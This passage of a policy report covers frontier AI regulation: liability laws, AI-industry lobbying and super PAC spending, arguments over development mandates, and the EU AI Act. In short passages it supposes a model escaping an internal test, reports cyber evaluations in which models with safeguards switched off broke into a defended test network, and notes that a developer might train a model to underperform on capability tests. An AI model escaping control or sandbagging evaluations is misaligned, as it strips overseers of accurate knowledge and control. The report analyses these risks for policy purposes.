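The problem is worse if the model acts by itself. Criminal laws generally require a person who meant to do wrong or was at least reckless, and there may be no such person when a model escapes from an internal test. Civil liability handles this case somewhat better. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the injury autonomously. A power company could therefore sue without facing that defense, but only after the blackout had happened.

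The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer more careful, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion has a model that could cause $1 trillion in damage, it can lose at most a tenth of what its victims would lose, so its owners have less reason to prevent the disaster than the public does. Insurance could help, but an insurer would need to judge the model's risks in advance, which would require the tests and audits that harm laws avoid.

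Even for the harms they cover, these laws often act too late to prevent the first injuries. Hayden cites Washington Post reporting that xAI's tools produced about 23,000 images containing child sexual abuse material in 11 days. Publishing such images was already a crime. A removal rule lets victims get each image taken down, but other people may have seen and copied it by then. A duty to test the image generator before release could have prevented some of the images from being made.

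Legislators could add duties of this kind to harm laws one risk at a time. When Brennen reviewed the states in July 2026, California was considering a bill that would require risk assessments before the release of companion chatbots. Such a bill might be easier to pass than a general safety standard, because it would be clear which harm the developer had to look for. This approach would be harder to apply to hacking. Developers train models to write and understand code because customers want that skill, and the ability to break into a power company's network can come with it. A law like Tennessee's, which applies to companies that knowingly train a model for a forbidden purpose, would not cover an ability that nobody intended to create.

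## How much did industry lobbying and money matter?

Most bills that would make AI companies meet an open-ended safety standard have failed. One obvious explanation is that the companies spent money to stop them. Social scientists had a theory of how companies block laws this way long before anyone proposed regulating AI.

### Why a few companies can defeat a popular law

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Each member of a large group benefits from a good law whether or not they help pass it, so most people leave the work to others. The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied similar reasoning to regulation. If a law puts its costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits over the whole public, the companies will fight it and most of the public will do nothing.

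Suppose a safety law would cost each of five AI companies $50 million a year and give each of 260 million American adults a benefit worth $2 a year. The law would be well worth passing, since its total benefits would be $520 million a year and its total costs $250 million. But if one company could raise the chance of defeating the law by 20 percentage points by spending $5 million on lobbying, it would avoid an expected $10 million in costs in the first year alone. A citizen who spent an hour writing to a legislator would be protecting only $2 a year, and the letter would almost certainly make no difference.

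Wilson thought such laws could pass. A politician or campaign group can organize on the public's behalf, as Scott Wiener and his bill's sponsors did in California, and wealthy donors can pay for the work. The theory also depends on the companies wanting the same thing, and AI companies often don't.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. By early 2026, one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI, according to Sludge's *AI boom on K Street* (2026).

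Spending has kept rising since then. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

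These totals are of little use for judging lobbying on any particular safety bill, because federal disclosure forms don't divide spending by bill and the same lobbyists may work on chip exports, data centers and government contracts. The totals also don't show which side a company took. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter, and Anthropic has supported some safety requirements.

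The technology industry spent $39 million on California state politics, tying oil and gas as the top spender, Pasadena Now reported. Meta accounted for nearly $30 million of that, including $20 million for a political committee that backs candidates who favor AI deregulation. In New York, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta focused their lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act while the act awaited Governor Hochul's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

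The specialist AI developers spent far less in California. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 on state lobbying in 2024, the year it opposed SB 1047, and a little over $155,000 in 2025, roughly the cost of one employee each year. Google spent about $10 million in 2024 fighting AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism, and more than $3.5 million on AI and technology budget issues in 2025. The drop is consistent with Google fighting SB 1047 harder than the milder SB 53, but the journalism bill could explain much of it.

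### The two campaign networks

Companies and their executives can also try to change who sits in Congress. They mostly do this through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees fought over AI in the 2026 midterms:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, which has funded an associated nonprofit; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
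| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. On the other side, Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave Public First's associated nonprofit millions more on the condition that none of it go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept. Even with that condition, a gift for other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

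The public can't trace all of the spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counts $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The party split is a poor guide to the money's purpose, because both networks spent heavily in Democratic primaries, where an attack on one Democrat helps another. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) describes committees on both sides also spending to influence state races, after states had led on regulation for three years.

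### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where his main contest was the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026. Leading the Future set out to defeat him, and Bores warned that its spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. The group replied that it supported regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, an Associated Press report (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Groups partly funded by Anthropic then supported Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million.

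Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Stan's figures for the two networks add up to about $23 million, while Sledge counted $21.3 million. By either count, more than a quarter of AI super PAC spending in the federal elections went to this primary.

It is hard to attribute Bores's loss to Leading the Future's money, because his supporters outspent the group by nearly two to one. He may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, in a crowded race that also included Jack Schlossberg, a Kennedy grandson. Leading the Future also gained little on policy, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. Bot Mutiny reported that Bores thought the money had made AI a more prominent political issue.

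His warning about deterrence could still be right, because a tally of wins and losses would leave out any legislators who were deterred. A legislator who watched an opponent's allies spend $8 million against Bores might decide that an AI bill wasn't worth the trouble, especially if they didn't expect $15 million in support.

### What the money achieved in November

Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026) reported that by April the industry groups had won nearly all the primaries they spent money on. But win rates are misleading because these groups often back candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future took as its model. Fairshake advertised a 92% success rate. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only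 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of that spending range from nearly $4.1 million (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*) to $4.8 million (Stan). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

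The election results don't show that supporting AI regulation wins elections or that taking industry money loses them. Most Republicans backed by either Public First or the industry's network lost, as one would expect in a year when Democrats won both chambers. Public First called the elections a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent, and he lost to Manny Rutinel. But it also lost in Alabama, where it had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary.

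The Leading the Future network now poses less of a threat than it did. It ended the cycle with just over $20 million, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Legislators who had avoided AI bills for fear of the network now have less reason to avoid them.

### How the companies' positions changed

OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted back and forth. Its CEO, Sam Altman, proposed a federal licensing agency in 2023, and a year later the company opposed California's SB 1047 because it thought safety rules should be federal. When California took up SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed all documents about the bill from Nathan Calvin, who was working on it for the advocacy group Encode. After the bill became law, the company asked Governor Newsom to treat its signature on the EU's voluntary code as compliance, according to The New Republic's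 *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*.

By July 2026, with federal legislation stalled, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was pursuing what he called "reverse federalism," setting national policy one state at a time. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that the company had endorsed the Illinois approach, including mandatory audits, and that even Calvin was pleasantly surprised. Meanwhile, Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of the largest donors to a network that wanted to override state laws. He gave as an individual, but legislators could reasonably have wondered which position to believe.

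Anthropic moved from asking for transparency rules to proposing federal evaluations of its models. Its draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would have required independent evaluators to assess developers and report any catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk closely followed California's, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

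Safety advocates attacked the draft as weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Hashim identified several reasons:

- Evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Companies could choose the least demanding one.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. The judge would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer.
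- The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model.
- States would lose their frontier laws, and state courts and legislatures could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

The July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary stop the release of a model that can hack a power company and defend the order afterward. Anthropic's draft would have required the government to win in court first, and the model could presumably have stayed on sale in the meantime.

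Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since the administration had forced it to withdraw two models in June. Hashim accepts that this experience shaped the draft but thinks the company put its own protection first. He also praises the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

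The chief executives were asking for more in public. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Such statements commit a company to little until it supports a specific bill that would bind it, and the October draft is a reason to wait for the bill's text.

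### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when a law or agency meant to control an industry comes to serve the industry instead. People make two opposing accusations of regulatory capture against AI companies.

Some critics accuse AI companies of buying weak rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. It argues that corporations tend to get the policies they paid for. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." He exaggerates, given what Public First spent on Bores, but the money supporting regulation also comes largely from people with a stake in an AI company.

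Others accuse the leading companies of wanting strict rules that would keep out competitors. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture." Strict rules can favor large companies because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $2 million audit would take 0.004% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue and 0.4% at one with $500 million.

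The main reply to Sacks's argument is that the revenue threshold in the state laws spares start-ups most of the duties until they are large. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought SB 1047 in 2024, which is hard to explain if strict rules mainly help the leading developers. His argument is more plausible for a licensing system in which officials relied on the largest companies for expertise, because those companies could shape the tests that newcomers had to pass.

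Personal ties are also weaker evidence of industry influence than critics suggest. The New Republic pointed out that Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead Newsom's working group, runs a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that had lobbied against SB 1047. But the group's report recommended more than the legislature was willing to enact, including testing by outside experts, which makes it less likely that Li was protecting her investors from regulation.

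### Did lobbying change the laws?

The best evidence that industry lobbying and money mattered is which provisions were dropped from the bills. Companies and trade groups objected to audits, release bans and large fines, and the final laws in California and New York had none of these. CSIS attributed the removal of New York's audit requirement to industry opposition. In 2024, Wiener made seven major changes to SB 1047 that Anthropic had requested in some form.

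Comparing what companies requested with how a bill changed can exaggerate the effect of lobbying, though. Suppose companies object to ten provisions of a bill and legislators remove all ten. If the legislators had already decided that eight were unworkable, lobbying caused only two of the removals. Wiener also refused some of Anthropic's requests, and some of Anthropic's objections may have been valid. Companies know more than legislators about how models are built, so a lobbyist can change a bill by pointing out a real mistake in it.

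Officials also had their own reasons. Hochul could say she wanted New York's law to match California's. Newsom wanted more evidence and had an industry to protect. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in the 1970s that business has a privileged position in politics because officials depend on it for jobs and investment. A governor who fears losing AI companies may weaken a bill without being lobbied, and that influence would not appear on any disclosure form. It may matter more in California than campaign money does.

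The companies also lost some important fights. California's legislature passed SB 1047 over the objections of most leading developers, and New York's passed a release ban. Many companies wanted preemption of state laws more than anything else from Congress, but attempts to pass it failed twice in 2025 and again in 2026. The industry paid Washington lobbyists $130 million in a year, so these losses suggest that money does not reliably buy policy.

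However, blocking a law is much easier than passing one, because a bill's opponents need to win at only one stage. Companies could not get preemption through Congress for some of the same reasons that safety groups could not get a development mandate through. In the states, companies did best with governors. One would expect a concentrated lobbying campaign to work there, since it has to persuade only one person, but governors also have the strongest worries about the state's economy.

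OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's audit requirement makes it less certain that the law was the industry's clearest defeat. If the company supported audits before the legislature voted, the law shows that a mandate can pass when a leading developer accepts it, but provides little evidence about whether one can pass when all of them resist. If the endorsement came only after the vote, it would suggest that OpenAI was adapting to a law it could no longer stop.

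### How to tell influence from agreement

A politician who sides with a company may have been persuaded or pressured, or may have agreed all along. The order of events would help distinguish these explanations, so Hochul's calendar and her staff's drafts would be more useful evidence than any total of lobbying expenses. If her office had drafted a version modeled on California's law before hearing from the companies, she more likely agreed with them already. Influence would be more likely if she changed her position soon after meeting them and nothing else had changed.

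Shared wording can also reveal influence. Newsom's veto message shares a phrase with an earlier letter from Lofgren, which suggests that she influenced him, but she is a member of Congress, and it is unclear who influenced her. Wiener called the letter from eight House Democrats "very odd" and said members of Congress had never lobbied against another of his bills. The New Republic's reporter spent hours trying to find out how much technology money those members' campaigns had received, without success. Even a large total would not have shown that the money changed their positions, since companies give to politicians who already agree with them.

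Researchers could avoid that problem by comparing legislators who were similar before the spending began, and they could try this in the next Congress. If fear of Leading the Future kept members from supporting strict bills, those in competitive primaries should become more willing to do so now that the network has done badly, while members in safe seats should change less. If both groups change by the same amount, the new majority or the summer's incidents would be a better explanation. Researchers would need recorded votes on development mandates to draw reliable conclusions, and Congress has not yet held any.

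## How strong are the arguments against development mandates?

Some people would oppose development mandates even without industry lobbying, because they think such laws would do more harm than good. Evidence from 2026 has weakened their claim that the risks are hypothetical but given more support to their claim that nobody knows how to measure safety.

### Are the risks too speculative?

One objection is that legislators should act on demonstrated dangers, and nobody has demonstrated the catastrophes that frontier bills are meant to prevent. Zoe Lofgren argued this against SB 1047 in 2024, and Newsom also asked for better evidence in his veto message. The position was reasonable at the time, since no model had yet reached the bill's compute threshold and the case for the bill rested largely on forecasts.

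This argument is now hard to defend for hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the models to find, and it followed many of the defensive practices experts recommend.

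GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, the best model had only just managed to break into a small, weakly defended network.

AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. So the test doesn't show that an ordinary customer could do the same with the public product. But a thief who stole the weights could also remove the safeguards, which is a reason to regulate how developers secure a model before they release it.

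The evidence on loss of control is weaker. Some of it concerns recursive self-improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

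Faster research would make supervision harder, but wouldn't necessarily make it fail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

Legislators don't need certainty to act, though. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so a law that cost $250 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced that chance by a quarter. But nobody knows whether the annual chance of losing control of an AI is 1%, 10% or close to zero, and people with different estimates will keep disagreeing about the law.

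### Can anyone define a safe model?

Opponents also argue that a mandate needs a standard, and that a legislature writing one today would probably get it wrong and then leave it in place for years. Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2024. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and found that its central requirements relied on measurements that don't exist. Researchers have no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons.

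Anthropic's own safety policy shows how much trouble an imprecise measure can cause. The policy has a threshold that is reached when AI roughly doubles the company's rate of progress. In August, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company conceded in a private version of the report that the speed-up might plausibly be more than twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

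Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's later assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. If a statute had imposed new duties at a factor of two, a court might have had to decide whether 1.97 was close enough.

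Companies can also draw conclusions their evidence doesn't adequately support. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

The best reply is that a law can require a developer to secure its model weights, keep records, run tests and admit auditors without defining a safe model. An inspector can check whether the developer did these things. Some dangerous abilities are also easier to measure than others, such as whether a model can break into a test network. OpenAI already classifies its models by such abilities. A model reaches its "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A regulator with access to the model could check OpenAI's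 classification.

Measuring a dangerous ability is still easier than judging whether a company's safeguards will contain it, and the AISI test did not measure safeguards. Tests can also become outdated quickly, as the models showed by beating Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Congress should therefore keep particular tests out of a statute. The lack of standards is a poor argument against security rules and audits, but it is a good argument against a general ban on unreasonably risky models, because officials would have to make a judgment that nobody can yet make reliably.

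### Do compute thresholds cover the wrong models?

The objection to compute thresholds is that they miss small, dangerous models and cover large, harmless ones. Real models support much of it:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probably below 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 10^25 | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | No |
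| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Unclear |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI, whose list of models above 10^25 operations includes none from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The figure for V4-Pro is a rough calculation, based on training a language model taking about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and TokenFeed reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 49 billion by 33 trillion gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the US threshold. Later training would bring the total to 10^26 only if it used more than nine times as much computing power as the original run.

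The threshold separates models of similar ability. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Grok 3 scores 138.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.3, a difference well within the margin of error, though Grok 3 apparently used at least 46 times as much computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* makes a similar point about Grok 4. Its developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller rivals.

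Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, and using more computing power when the model answers questions. The thresholds it reviewed don't count computing power used after training.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against relying on training compute alone. It also warned that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss companies like DeepSeek. SB 53's revenue threshold only narrows the law further, so it doesn't cover any models that the compute threshold misses.

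Defenders reply that the threshold only determines which developers must check their models for danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favors compute because it is objective and allows officials to intervene early. Including a large, harmless model is a minor error that gives its developer some extra testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous small model is serious, but small models have tended to reach a given level of ability some months after the leading ones. Rules for the leading developers could therefore give officials early notice of what smaller models will soon be able to do.

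*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some researchers defend compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside better measures of risk. The examples support the last view. A compute threshold is a useful first screen, but a law that relies on it alone will miss dangerous models.

### What about small developers and open weights?

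Fei-Fei Li and other critics of SB 1047 feared that it would hurt start-ups, academic researchers and developers who publish their weights. Some supporters of audits share part of this concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might not launch a product. Khan compares audit and testing requirements to a tollbooth that start-ups must pass through to enter the frontier market.

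There is a fairly strong reply to the argument that mandates would burden small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. A $2 million audit, for example, would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run. A law can also phase in duties as a company grows, as the state laws and the July FRONTIER Act do.

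Mandates are harder to apply to open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, fix it or shut it down, and users can remove its safeguards. A duty to prevent later misuse could therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights. That would be a real loss, because open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier.

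The risks are growing too. The Decoder reported that AISI gave open models 70 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from November 2025. These tasks are much narrower than breaking into a whole network. But if open models stay four to eight months behind, one with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability could be available to download in the first half of 2027.

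A law could treat most open models leniently and require tests only before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable one. This would spare most academics and start-ups. Legislators would still have to decide whether some models are too dangerous to publish, and no law can give a developer control over copies that other people already have.

### Would restraint give China the lead?

The Trump administration has been the most prominent source of the argument that mandates could make the United States lose its AI lead to China. According to CSIS, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" so that the United States could win the global AI race. The argument holds only if mandates would slow US companies significantly, Chinese companies would not slow down too, and the US lead is small enough to lose.

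The US lead over China does seem small. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the leading US models. A delay of several months could therefore matter a great deal, depending on what the law delayed.

If a regulator took three months to review a finished model while the developer kept training its next one, the developer would lose three months of sales but little of its technical lead. If the law also stopped training and internal use during the review, an eight-month lead could shrink to five months. The China objection is therefore a serious argument against limits on the pace of development, like those the SAFE AI Act would allow, but a weak one against annual audits.

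Some mandates would help protect the US lead over China. Chinese developers could catch up at once by stealing a leading model's weights, so requiring US developers to secure their weights serves the same goal as export controls. Access to chips also affects the race. Pressure to use Chinese-made chips probably led to a failed training run that delayed DeepSeek's V4 model by months, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. A US safety review of similar length would matter, but it would be one of several factors.

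No US statute has yet delayed a frontier model, so nobody has measured how much a mandate would shrink the US lead over China. The administration itself restricted model releases in 2026, which suggests that even officials who worry about China accept some delay when a model looks dangerous enough.

### What does the Constitution allow?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states, within limits, require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

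A frontier developer could argue that its opinion about whether a model might escape human control is just as controversial. The state would answer that it is asking about the safety of the company's own product. Incident reports and test results should be easier to defend than forecasts, because they are closer to plain facts.

The free speech objection applies more to disclosure duties, which many companies prefer, than to a duty to secure weights or test a model. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend than a security or testing duty, because some courts have treated computer code as speech and might extend that protection to weights.

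The Constitution's Commerce Clause also limits states, which may not discriminate against trade from other states or burden it too heavily. The administration's litigation task force can argue that state AI laws break this rule, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument harder to win. In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that large effects outside a state are enough to make a law invalid.

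A state law covering models sold within its borders therefore has a good chance of surviving. One that regulated a training run in another state, for a model nobody offered locally, would be more vulnerable. Congress wouldn't have this problem, because the Constitution gives it power over interstate commerce.

### Legislate too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can easily redirect it but can't foresee the harms. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it has become expensive.

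Frontier AI fits this pattern only partly. In 2023, legislators had little evidence of severe risk, but OpenAI supported licensing and no campaign network was fighting over AI. By 2026, legislators had much better evidence, but industry-affiliated groups had more than $180 million for the midterms. However, some companies had also become more willing to accept audits and government testing.

Technical changes may be harder to reverse than political ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers may learn to train dangerous models across many computing clusters, each too small for officials to monitor. Governments could respond by limiting the size or memory of unmonitored clusters, or by having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Each step would intrude on more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A government that waits may therefore need a more intrusive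 law.

Faster research also makes waiting a greater disadvantage. If progress is now twice as fast, as much of it would happen during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay as used to happen in three years. Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress takes more than a doubling in the speed of researchers' work. Progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms alone would have to improve two to three times as fast to double it. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, so in a simple model researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten times, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, but the uncertainty is large.

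### How could a law keep up?

Congress could set the goals and let an agency write the detailed rules. The agency could then replace an outdated test without waiting for a vote. But US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and justify the result, which takes time. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Frequent revisions also give companies repeated chances to influence the standards, especially if the agency relies on those companies for expertise.

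Officials could also update the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes regular meetings of an expert panel and a regulator that can act quickly on its advice. But officials would have reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. CSIS counted three in May 2026, so the projection may have been too high, or companies may now reveal too little for outsiders to count. If the number of models does grow as fast as projected, the regulator will need to raise the threshold to keep its work manageable.

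No single compute threshold can catch every dangerous model without also affecting ordinary users, and better training methods would push officials to lower it. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing power needed for several harmful uses of AI with that needed for ordinary work such as spam detection, transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures. The two overlapped so much that limits low enough to block the attacks would also have disrupted many legitimate businesses and researchers.

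A third approach ties the duties to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. DeepSeek V4-Pro is about eight months behind, so it would probably qualify despite its low training compute. A model that stopped improving would no longer qualify once the best models were more than a year ahead.

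The drawback is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies. The developer can't know before training, so this trigger works badly for duties such as securing the weights from the start. A developer might also train its model to do poorly on the tests. Some specialized models could be dangerous despite low general scores, and tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

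Combining the methods would avoid some of these problems. A compute threshold could trigger basic security and testing requirements before a model's abilities are known, and the test results could trigger stricter duties. Officials would also need the power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold, as the European Union can. This system would be more accurate than any single number, but companies would find it harder to predict, and the government would need enough skilled staff to run it.

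### Which objections would remain after better drafting

Better drafting could deal with most of the complaints about thresholds and small companies. Congress could avoid the limits on state power by passing a federal law. It could reduce the free speech problem by requiring developers to disclose facts instead of opinions, and could keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one duty. The concern about writing the wrong test into a statute is also mostly a drafting problem, although letting an agency choose the test has its own drawbacks.

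Other objections apply to every development mandate to some degree. Evidence about loss of control will probably stay incomplete until it is too late to be useful. Nobody can yet show reliably that a powerful model's safeguards are good enough. A US law can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad, and any rule that slows US development could help competitors.

These problems matter most for laws that slow development or require difficult judgments. The Illinois audit avoids most of them because the auditor checks whether a company did what it promised. A release ban like SB 1047's would require a court or regulator to decide how much risk is unreasonable. But an audit can't stop a developer from releasing a model that can hack a power company. If legislators enact only the duties that are easiest to defend, developers will still decide whether to release such models.

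## How did the European Union pass duties on model developers?

The European Union has binding duties of the kind that mostly failed to pass in the United States. Its AI Act, a 2024 law on many uses of AI, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 to any company that sells such a model in the EU, including American companies.

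### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties on developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in US state laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. About 18 models were above the EU threshold in May 2026, compared with three above the American one, according to the Epoch AI estimates that CSIS used.

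The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
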